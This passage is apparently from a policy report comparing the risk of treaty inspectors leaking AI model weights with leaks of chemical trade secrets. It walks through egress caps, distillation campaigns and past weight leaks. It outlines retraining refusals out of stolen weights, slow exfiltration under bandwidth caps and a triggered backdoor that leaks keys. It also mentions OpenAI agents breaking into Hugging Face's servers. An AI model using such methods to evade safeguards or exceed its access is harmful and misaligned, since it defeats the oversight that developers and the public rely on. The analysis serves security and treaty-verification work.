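A developer or a government can cut off a subscriber's access to a model. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, gave this as a reason to publish weights, telling Journal du Net that it is much harder to cut off access to a model once copies are all over the internet. Stock presents this as a benefit to customers, but it would be a serious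 problem for a company whose weights had leaked.

The holder can also use the model privately. A bank can analyse confidential documents without sending them to an outside company, which Spider's Web considers the main advantage of Mistral's release. The same privacy would hide a criminal's requests from the developer. Licence terms would not restrain a thief. Mistral, for example, lets people use and modify its model for free but requires a separate licence from anyone who sells access to it as a service.

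Some safeguards are separate from the model and don't come with the weights. Mistral monitors requests on its own servers and automatically blocks malicious ones, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. It has warned that anyone who runs the open weights must provide their own checks.

Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Mistral reports that its model refused 96.6 per cent of harmful requests on average across three tests. A fresh copy would refuse just as often, but its holder can retrain it by the same method, using examples that reward an answer where the developer rewarded a refusal. This needs far less computing power than the original training, because the model already contains the knowledge and only its response to certain requests has to change.

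Cybersecurity tests suggest how much ability such safeguards can hold back. Tom's Hardware published results for seven models on three tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on one test and zero on another, with a note that it had declined some tasks. The zero probably reflects refusals more than a lack of skill. A subscriber has to accept those refusals, but someone with Astra's weights could run the model without any outside filter and try to train the refusals away.

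A copy of this kind could also undermine an AI treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that many possible agreements would depend on monitoring every running copy of a model. One approach they consider promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely. An inspector who carried the weights out would defeat the purpose of the inspection by creating an unmonitored copy.

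### What the copy lacks

A copy of the weights does not include the training data. A model can repeat some passages word for word, but nobody can recover the whole collection of text from its weights. Mistral has published weights for some time without publishing its data. For Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records that the weights are available but that there is no information on the data for either the early or the later stages of training. LeMagIT reports that Mistral has disclosed only broad categories of data, including public web pages, private collections used with permission and computer-generated text. The company describes its filtering only as a proprietary combination of methods.

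The copy also lacks the training recipe, meaning the order of the data, the settings at each stage and the tasks the model practised on. Mistral's researchers told Journal du Net that they had built a system to generate hundreds of thousands of environments where the model practised mathematics, programming and searching for security flaws. They also used new reinforcement learning algorithms, and Stock said the company has techniques that others lack. The finished weights contain the result of this training, but not the algorithmic secrets behind it.

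The three extra weeks of training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, from 28 to 41 per cent, according to Lautier. Someone who had stolen the preview weights on 6 October would have had the weaker model, without the training recipe that improved it.

The file also contains no record of failed experiments. If a team tries ten ways of mixing its data and keeps the best, the weights reflect only the one that worked. A rival who copies the model and wants to improve on it may spend months trying the other nine. The people who remember those failures and the people who would build the next model still work for the developer.

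Mistral's business suggests that what a company keeps after publishing its weights is worth a great deal. Investors valued Mistral at more than €21 billion in September, nine months after it gave away the weights of its previous large model and shortly before it gave away the next one. They were presumably paying for the team, the customers, the computing power and future models. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose more by publishing their weights, because their best models are stronger than anything a competitor can download. Mistral had less of a lead to give up, since Mistral Large 4 ranked below at least five free Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's general index.

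A copy of the weights gives its holder the model's answers and the means of producing them, but not the ability to develop the next model. A thief who runs a chatbot service has everything needed to answer users' questions today, but the developer keeps improving its model. Mistral plans a major update within two months of the October preview.

A competent AI laboratory would gain more than this. It could start training its next model from the stolen weights instead of random ones, saving much of the training that went into them. It could also use distillation, training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Paying customers can attempt this too, but the developer may notice and block them. Someone with the weights can ask as many questions as their chips can handle, and can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, including those it doesn't choose. Mistral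 also claims that its model can independently complete tasks that used to take people several days, so a laboratory could use the copy to help develop its successor.

A laboratory that already has the chips, data and staff would use stolen weights to fill a gap, much as a chemical company might use the name of the one additive it lacks. But the weights would also be useful to someone with a few chips and no data or staff, whereas the additive's name is useless without a chemical plant.

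## Which secret is easier to remove unnoticed?

Model weights look harder to remove unnoticed than chemical process secrets. Anyone who wants a copy of the weights has to get a very large file out of the building, and a company can watch for that. A chemist who has learned which additive a rival uses can leave without carrying anything a guard could find.

### What a person can remember

A page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes. Even if each byte took up only one character on paper, the 1.05 terabytes of Mistral Large 4 would fill

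1.05 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 3,000 bytes per page = 350 million pages

Reading the printed weights at a page a minute, day and night, would take about 665 years. The pages would contain only numbers, with no visible pattern.

An inspector could not remove much more in a notebook. A hundred pages of notes would hold 300 kilobytes, or one part in 3.5 million of the file, and a fragment that small is worthless. Even the compressed 233-gigabyte version would fill about 78 million pages.

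The pressure at Oppau, by contrast, takes three digits to write down, and the name and proportion of a catalyst additive might take 30 characters. An inspector could remember either for years. Escorts check the inspectors' hard drives at the end of a CWC inspection, but they would find no trace of a memorized secret. The company might never learn of the loss unless a rival's product improved for no obvious reason.

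Larger chemical secrets, like weights, are too big to memorise. To steal DuPont's basic data for a 60,000-ton plant, a thief would need papers or files, which escorts can look for.

### How an egress limit works

A company can ban storage devices and search for them, and it can put an egress limit on its network.

The limit can't be zero, because the model's answers have to get out, but it can be low, because answers are small. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so a server that produces 1,000 tokens a second sends out only 32 kilobits a second. The company sets the limit slightly above what its answers need, and anyone sending out weights could use only that spare capacity without disrupting normal service.

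Suppose the spare capacity is 1 megabit (a million bits) a second. The eight-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would take

(1.05 × 10¹² × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8.4 million seconds

or about 97 days. The table gives the time for each version, and the share of the file that could leave in 96 hours, the longest inspection that the CWC allows at a Schedule 2 site.

| Version | File size | Time at 1 megabit a second | Share that could leave in 96 hours |
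|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit | 1.05 TB | 97 days | 4% |
| Four-bit | 610 GB | 56 days | 7% |
| Smallest two-bit | 298 GB | 28 days | 14% |
| One-bit | 233 GB | 22 days | 19% |

A cap at this level would be enough for a visit of a few days. But if evaluators stayed for four months, as Apollo Research's team did at OpenAI, the same spare capacity could carry about 1.3 terabytes. For a stay that long, the company would need a lower cap or an alarm that detects a small but steady flow.

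Unlike most secrets, model weights can become easier to guard as they become more valuable, if the added value comes from a larger model and the cap on outbound data stays fixed. Copying out a model ten times the size of Mistral Large 4 at the same rate would take more than two and a half years.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the non-profit SL5 Task Force, describes a very strict version of this. It puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so the limit should hold even if nobody notices an attempt to get around it.

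Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. They suggest keeping the outputs small by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by combining results before they leave.

A company that uses a model for its own research, the paper's main example, could probably manage this, but it would be harder for a public chatbot service. Suppose a service sends its customers 10 million tokens a second, or 320 megabits. A cap only 1 per cent above that would leave 3.2 megabits a second spare, enough to send out the eight-bit file in a month.

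The cap also restricts the company's own transfers. Under the draft, any that exceed it must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

### What developers have in place

Anthropic has described its own egress limits, which it introduced as part of ASL-3, a security standard announced on 22 May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The standard involves more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a rule that company computers run only approved programs.

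At the time, Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary". It expected to reach a point where an intruder would find it very difficult to get the weights out before the company noticed, which implies it was not there yet. It designed the controls mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, and listed better protection against sophisticated insiders as future work.

A treaty inspector could be both an insider and an agent of a state that wants the weights. Inspectors are allowed into the building, and under the CWC the company has no say in who they are.

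The usual yardstick for such threats is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. It defines five security levels according to the attackers that a system can resist. A system at level 1 can keep out only amateurs. The report also identifies 38 kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company.

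*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, uses the same scale of attackers. Level 3 security should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A company that expected a rival government to recruit an inspector would want at least level 4.

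Some developers may not have met even Level 2, which requires a company to keep its weights only on servers, never on laptops. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but that this would probably become less common.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. They thank OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic, among others, for contributing, but note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft is a proposal and does not describe how any company protects its weights today.

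The draft would make it hard for an inspector to take anything bulky. Visitors to the secure areas would have an escort at all times, and the company would log everything they did. Nobody could bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. Computers with access to the weights would run only software that the company had tested and signed. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help, and a treaty inspector would be harder to vet than an employee.

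So in principle weights are much harder to remove unnoticed than a reaction temperature. In practice the difference depends on the company, and no published evidence shows that any developer can reliably stop an insider who has a state's help.

### Equipment inside the boundary

A company's cap on data transfer limits only the connections it covers, so it would not apply to a device that inspectors brought with its own connection to the outside.

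*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of equipment that could check how a company uses its chips. Sensors would measure things like power use, which reveal very little about the values of the weights. Network taps would sit inside the boundary, where data moves quickly, and intercept the data that chips exchange, which might include the weights themselves. Baker and colleagues want extensive vetting and constraints for both kinds, and say that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies they describe.

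Inspectors might accept a cap on their own equipment, because a similar limit on AI chips could help them do their job. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Chips that train a model together have to share the adjustments to its weights, and a full set of adjustments contains about as many numbers as the model. A connection too slow to share these adjustments efficiently would also be too slow to copy the weights quickly.

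### Algorithmic secrets

An inspector who cannot memorise the weights might still memorise how the company trained them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some of the most valuable methods in AI have no "size defense". Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Attention lets the model work out how much each part of a text matters to each other part. Experts at their workshop said that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

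Another of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that made chatbots much more useful. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. An engineer could remember that description as easily as a chemist could remember an additive. Someone who had learned of the method before its publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, though the method alone would not have given them a model to run.

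The gains from such methods add up quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. In a year, this multiplies the effect of the same chips by

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

At that rate, a company that obtained eight months of a competitor's unpublished improvements could train the same model in the same time with 2,000 chips instead of 4,000. The estimate covers many methods together, so it does not give the value of any single one.

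The recipient of a secret training method needs chips, data and engineers to use it. Someone without them may have little use for the method except to sell it. A leading AI company already has all three and can often try a new method by changing its software, whereas a chemical company may have to modify a reactor. A rival could therefore probably use a short algorithmic secret at least as easily as the name of an additive.

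Some algorithmic secrets are long. A complete system for training a model can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. An inspector would have to copy that code, much as Liew needed DuPont's drawings and data.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the secrets so that few people know all of them. At the strictest level, nobody with access to one of the most sensitive areas may work in another, and staff may face travel restrictions and even have to live on site. It's hard to see how a treaty could impose this on inspectors, who have to go home and report to an international organisation. Dividing access this way would also hinder their work, because judging how a company trained a model could require seeing several areas at once.

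This advice comes from a literature search and the judgement of 20 experts, not from a count of actual leaks. The experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

Algorithmic secrets put an AI company in much the same position as a chemical company, and they do not make the weights any easier to remove. But algorithmic secrets and weights are hard to separate during an inspection. An inspector who asks how a company made a model safe may hear about its training methods, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create them.

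### Imitating a model from its answers

An egress limit has to let the model's answers through, and enough answers can help a competitor build an imitation by distillation, which means training a new model on those answers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude in this way without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, an upgrade that a stolen copy of the older weights would not have provided.

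Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June letter to two American senators. It claimed that people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day.

The American government followed in September with a joint security advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024.

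China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim in the South China Morning Post that an American company, Thinking Machines, did something similar, using models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

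The accusers supplied the figures for the number of exchanges, and the imitators' gains are even less certain. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not measure them precisely. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't claim that it produces an exact copy. An imitation has different weights and may fail where the original succeeds.

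Still, the amount of data is small. If each exchange contains 1,000 tokens of answer, or about 4 kilobytes, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation would come to 64 gigabytes, and the 28.8 million in the letter to about 115. At 1 megabit a second, the first set would take about 6 days to send out and the second about 11, compared with 97 for the weights of Mistral Large 4. A cap on outgoing data that protects the weights can therefore let through enough answers to train an imitation. Thiergart and colleagues account for this by treating a model's outputs, as well as its weights, as something to protect.

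Competitors can also study what chemical companies sell, but a rival who buys a sack of titanium dioxide and analyses it learns little about the reactor's temperature or the burner's design. A model's answers are more revealing, because they are examples of exactly what an imitator wants a model to produce.

Inspectors would add little to this risk for a model that is already on sale, since any customer can ask it questions. They might add more for an unreleased model, or for a version without the usual refusals. But an inspection would probably need far fewer than 640,000 exchanges a day, and the company could count every question the inspectors asked.

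## What does a single breach cost?

A breach, meaning any unauthorised disclosure of a protected secret, can cost the secret's owner money, make the owner's country lose its lead over a rival, and help someone harm people unconnected to either. The damage therefore depends on who obtains the secret as well as what it is. When a company's cheaper way to make a pigment leaks, the company loses money but hardly anyone else is affected. If a criminal gang obtains a model that can plan cyberattacks, most of the victims may never have heard of the company that trained it.

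### What the owner loses

The owner of a stolen secret still has it. A chemical company can go on running its process, and an AI company can go on selling answers from its model. What they may lose is exclusivity value, which is what a secret is worth to its owner because others do not have it:

exclusivity value = profit as the only holder − profit once others have the secret

Suppose a developer expects to earn $1.5 billion from a model, but only $500 million if a competitor starts selling the same one. The exclusivity value is $1 billion. The training cost doesn't change this figure, whether it was $100 million or $3 billion, because the developer has already spent that money.

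Development cost instead measures how much the taker saves. American officials often describe the imitation of American models this way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* makes the same point about the security agencies' September advisory. Such savings indicate what the imitators may have gained, but not how much business the American developers lost.

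The amount that recipients of stolen weights save can differ greatly from the amount the developer loses. An intelligence agency that ran a stolen model only on its own computers might save billions of dollars without taking any customers from the developer. If someone posted the same weights on the internet, the developer could lose most of its exclusivity value, even though few of the people who downloaded them could have afforded to train such a model.

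Development cost affects whether a model's owner builds another, because a company that expects its models to leak has less reason to spend $3 billion on a new one.

### What the owner's country loses

One country's lead over another in AI is easier to measure in months than in dollars. Suppose one country's best developer is eight months ahead of another's. If the second country steals the newest model, both countries immediately have equally good models to use. The gap opens again when the first country finishes its next model, unless the second has used the copy to speed up its own research.

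The months in between could matter a great deal. A government with a model that is good at finding software flaws can fix its own systems before anyone else knows about the flaws. If a rival has the same model, it can also find the flaws and attack systems that nobody has fixed yet.

The company does not bear this loss, so it may spend less on security than its government would like. Chemical secrets can also matter to states. Ammonia is a raw material for explosives, which is one reason the Allies were interested in Oppau. But most processes that CWC inspectors see today are unlikely to affect the balance of power.

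A rival state can also shorten the American lead without stealing any weights. CyberScoop reported that the American agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI development strategy. According to eSecurity Planet, the agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew. China denies the allegations. If the agencies are right, American developers' secrecy protects a shorter lead than it seems to, and a theft of weights would remove only the part of the lead that distillation had not already removed.

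### Harm from misuse

Anthropic revealed in September 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it found to improve its safeguards. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees, whereas a stolen copy would not.

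The harm depends heavily on where the copy ends up. A government might use it against foreign networks but guard it closely enough to keep it from criminals. That would limit the harm only while the government's own security held. If the weights reached a public website, anyone with suitable hardware could use them.

People who download a leaked model may become victims too, because they cannot be sure the file is genuine. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small open model from Alibaba. When given a certain trigger, the altered model disclosed the passwords and keys for the user's project. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of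 a model's parameters. In a joint paper on the risks of open models, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a cryptographic signature, which shows whether a file matches the one the developer published, but a developer is unlikely to sign a stolen copy.

Wider access to a model can also do some good. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July letter that open weights help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Hugging Face used open models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed ones had blocked some of the work. A stolen model would probably help defenders less than a published one, since law-abiding companies would be more hesitant than criminals to run it.

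A leaked chemical process could be dangerous too, if it showed someone how to make a toxic chemical or one of its ingredients. But that person would still need raw materials and equipment, and governments control trade in some of those materials.

### A worked example

Exclusivity value is the easiest of these losses to calculate. Every number in the following example is invented. The example leaves out strategic advantage and misuse, so it probably understates the loss from a leak of weights.

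A chemical company makes 500,000 tonnes of a product a year, and a secret process saves it $5 a tonne, or $2.5 million a year. The process will keep its advantage for ten years. An inspector leaks it at the start, and a rival spends three years working out how to use it. For the remaining seven years the rival reproduces 30 per cent of the advantage, and competition between the two companies costs the owner the same share:

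$5 × 500,000 tonnes × 7 years × 0.3 = $5.25 million

If a new AI model's weights have an exclusivity value of $1 billion, and a copy that works as well as the original becomes available to everyone, the developer loses the full $1 billion. This is the worst case, because a copy that stayed inside one government would cost the developer much less.

Now suppose that each inspection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak. The chance that one inspection passes safely is 0.999, and the chance that 50 in a row do is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.951. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

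1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 per cent

Multiplying this by the cost of a leak gives the expected loss, which is the average over many imagined repetitions:

- Chemical process: 0.049 × $5.25 million ≈ $0.26 million
- Model weights: 0.049 × $1 billion ≈ $49 million

The $49 million figure is an average. In about 95 cases out of 100, a developer would lose nothing, and in the other five it would lose $1 billion. A large company might be able to treat the risk as a cost of $49 million, but a smaller one might not survive a leak.

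The chance of a leak grows with the number of inspections, as the table shows for several levels of risk.

| Risk per inspection | After 10 inspections | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 39% | 87% |

One chemical plant would never receive 50 inspections in ten years under the present system. A Schedule 2 site in Britain can expect one every three or four years, or about three over the life of this process. Three inspections would carry a 0.3 per cent chance of a leak and an expected loss of about $16,000. Fifty inspections would be realistic only for a company that used the same process at many plants. An AI developer inspected every month would reach 50 in just over four years.

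The formula also assumes that inspections carry independent risks of a breach, which may be wrong. If a foreign intelligence service has recruited an inspector, every visit by that person is dangerous, while a visit by an honest and careful team may carry almost no risk. An average risk of 1 in 1,000 could mean a small risk on every visit or a large risk on a few. Nobody has measured the rate for AI inspections, because none have taken place under a treaty.

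### How quickly weights lose value

Exclusive access to a model loses value as free alternatives catch up with it. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI measured how far open models lag. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

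The measured gap between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so it is unclear which model is better. Edwards and Emberson count an open model as having caught up if it has at least a 5 per cent chance of being ahead. When they required a higher score instead, the average gap grew to six months.

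They also warn that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

Other measurements give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis and found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

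None of these researchers measured value in dollars. As a rough assumption, suppose that a model's exclusivity value halves every four months. After a year it has halved three times:

$1 billion × (½)³ = $125 million

If the 50 inspectors' visits exposed only year-old models, the expected loss would fall from $49 million to about $6 million, which is still more than 20 times the figure for the chemical process.

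The next table shows how much the cost of a leak depends on the rate of ageing. The last column gives the age at which a leaked model would cost its owner the same $5.25 million as the leaked process.

| Time for value to halve | Value after a year | Expected loss over 50 inspections | Age at which the losses are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | $87 million | $4 million | 2 years 2 months |
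| 4 months | $125 million | $6 million | 2 years 6 months |
| 6 months | $250 million | $12 million | 3 years 9 months |
| 7 months | $305 million | $15 million | 4 years 5 months |

Assuming a steady halving may overstate the exclusivity value of old models. If customers switched as soon as a free model was just as good, a closed model's exclusivity value would fall close to zero after four months, rather than to half. But Epoch's point about private tests suggests that a free model with the same public score may not do a customer's work equally well. Prices and sales of ageing models would be better evidence than test scores, but developers rarely publish sales for each model.

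Weights lose value as a model ages, but this limits the cost of a breach less if inspectors see the latest model on every visit. Each time the developer replaces its model, the secret at risk is again worth $1 billion. Inspectors would probably want to examine new models, since people understand their dangers least. By contrast, a chemical process that stays in use for ten years steadily loses its advantage, so a leak in the ninth year costs much less than one in the first.

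The danger from misuse of a leaked model does not necessarily fall at the same rate as the developer's commercial advantage. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers today will be just as capable in two years. The attack may fail by then if the hospital has fixed its systems, and the leaked copy will add little to the danger if equally capable models are free to download.

### Which inputs would reverse the ranking

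No plausible leak of the bulk chemical process in the example could cost its owner as much as a leak of the year-old model weights. Even if the rival copied the whole process on the first day, the owner would lose at most $2.5 million a year for ten years, or $25 million. With the other inputs unchanged, the process would have to save $119 a tonne for its loss to match that of the year-old weights, and $952 a tonne to match that of the new ones.

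Some secrets in the chemical and biological industries are worth that much. Tucker's article in MIT Technology Review reports that William Muth, a scientist at the drug company Lilly, valued the genetically engineered bacterium that produces human insulin at more than $1 billion. Drug companies were then arguing for strict limits on inspections, so he had no reason to understate the figure. But if a rival could reproduce even 30 per cent of that value, the owner would lose $300 million, more than the developer would lose from a leak of any model older than about seven months.

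A speciality chemical could produce a similar result. Suppose a company earns an extra $60 million a year for ten years because it knows of one additive, and a rival with a similar plant needs a year to start using it and then takes half of the advantage. The owner loses

$60 million × 9 years × 0.5 = $270 million

The table compares this invented process with the bulk one.

| Leaked process | Loss to its owner | Loss from new weights | Loss from year-old weights | Loss from three-year-old weights |
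|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk chemical | $5.25 million | $1 billion | $125 million | $2 million |
| Speciality chemical | $270 million | $1 billion | $125 million | $2 million |

The risk of a leak may also differ between the two industries, since weights are harder to carry out than the name of an additive. If the risk for the bulk process were 1 in 1,000, the risk would have to be about 1 in 190,000 for the new weights, or about 1 in 24,000 for the year-old weights, for the expected losses to be equal. Good security might keep the risk that low, but there is no record of inspections to check this against.

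If one inspection in ten leaked the chemical company's bulk process, a leak would be almost certain after 50 inspections. The expected loss would still be only $5.2 million.

The assumption that the developer loses everything is probably the weakest part of the calculation. If a foreign government kept the copy to itself and the developer lost only half a per cent of its exclusivity value, a breach of even a new model would cost the developer slightly less than a breach of the bulk process. The developer's country could still lose much of its lead even though the commercial loss was small, so the company's accounts would be a poor guide to how serious the breach was.

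### Meta's LLaMA

The best-known leak of weights happened to Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2023. On 24 February, Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers whom it approved case by case and who agreed not to use the models commercially. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to each other. No central computer has to hold the file, so nobody can remove it by shutting one down. The four LLaMA models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they would take up about 236 gigabytes in total, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection could download in just over five hours.

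Users soon put copies on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a website for sharing code. CyberScoop reported at the time that someone asked Meta to add the BitTorrent link to its own GitHub page.

Meta tried to get the copies taken down. Vice reported on its first requests. A Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, told users in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had objected to one of the copies on the site, and invited Meta and the uploader to discuss it in public.

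On 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about the llama-dl project. Meta said that most of the project's forks, which are copies made by other users, infringed its rights to the same extent as the original. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 projects.

The request succeeded on GitHub, but it could not affect BitTorrent or the copies on people's own computers. Meta seems to have recovered no control over the model, and people who already had it could keep using it.

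It is hard to tell how much this harmed Meta. The company planned to give LLaMA to researchers for free, and it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, according to Epoch AI's table. Meta would probably not have done that if it had depended on keeping LLaMA exclusive. LLaMA is also outdated. The largest Llama 2 model scores 113 on Epoch's index, compared with 152 for Kimi K2.6, so hardly anyone would now bother to steal the original LLaMA.

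### The Mistral leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unknown model to Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized" ("quantized" means compressed).

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. He called it an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. Mistral had compressed the leaked copy and watermarked it with a hidden mark of its origin.

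Mensch appears to have left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he did not publicly ask the site to remove the files. They were still up when VentureBeat published its report, and another user had already converted the model back to an uncompressed format. The conversion could not restore the lost precision, but it probably made the model easier to retrain. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the file, but it did not stop people from copying it.

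Mistral had finished the main part of training the leaked model, which Mensch described as old, only four months before the leak, on the day it released Mistral 7B in late September 2023. The Decoder reported that in early tests by users, the leaked model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most cases, and sometimes beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral had not published. Four months of progress had therefore not made the model obsolete, although the tests were informal and Mistral may already have had something better in development.

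Before the leaks, Meta and Mistral had deliberately given copies of the weights to people outside the company, and in each case one of those people passed the files on. Treaty inspectors would also have permission to be near the weights, but a company would not need to give them a copy. The two cases are therefore stronger evidence about what happens after a leak than about how likely an inspector is to cause one.

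The Mistral and Meta cases are also weak evidence of how much a leading closed developer would lose. Mistral was already giving away some of its models, and Meta soon did the same. Neither had a model as strong as GPT-4, which OpenAI kept closed. No real case therefore supports the $1 billion figure in the worked example.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

No theft of a leading closed developer's weights appears to have become public in 2025 or by early December 2026. According to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code* (2026), a packaging error led Anthropic to release 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its tool for connecting Claude to a programmer's files. The code revealed some of Anthropic's technology and internal plans, but nobody could have used it to run Claude without the weights.

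The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none took place. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require leading AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but each state defines the term differently. LawAI, which studies the law on AI, points out that companies may be reluctant to disclose serious incidents unless they have to. It also says it is far from clear that these laws required a report even of the Hugging Face break-in. A company could keep quiet about a theft of its weights, or might never notice that someone had copied them.

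## Which limits on inspectors' access would still work for weights?

A company may never learn that someone has copied its weights, and if it does, it can't recall the copies. It therefore depends on rules that stop inspectors from copying the weights.

Most of the Chemical Weapons Convention's (CWC) preventive rules are in two annexes. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, or Confidentiality Annex, limits what inspectors may ask for and take away. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, or Verification Annex, governs what they do at a site, with general rules in Part II and rules for challenge inspections in Part X.

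### Asking for and taking as little as possible

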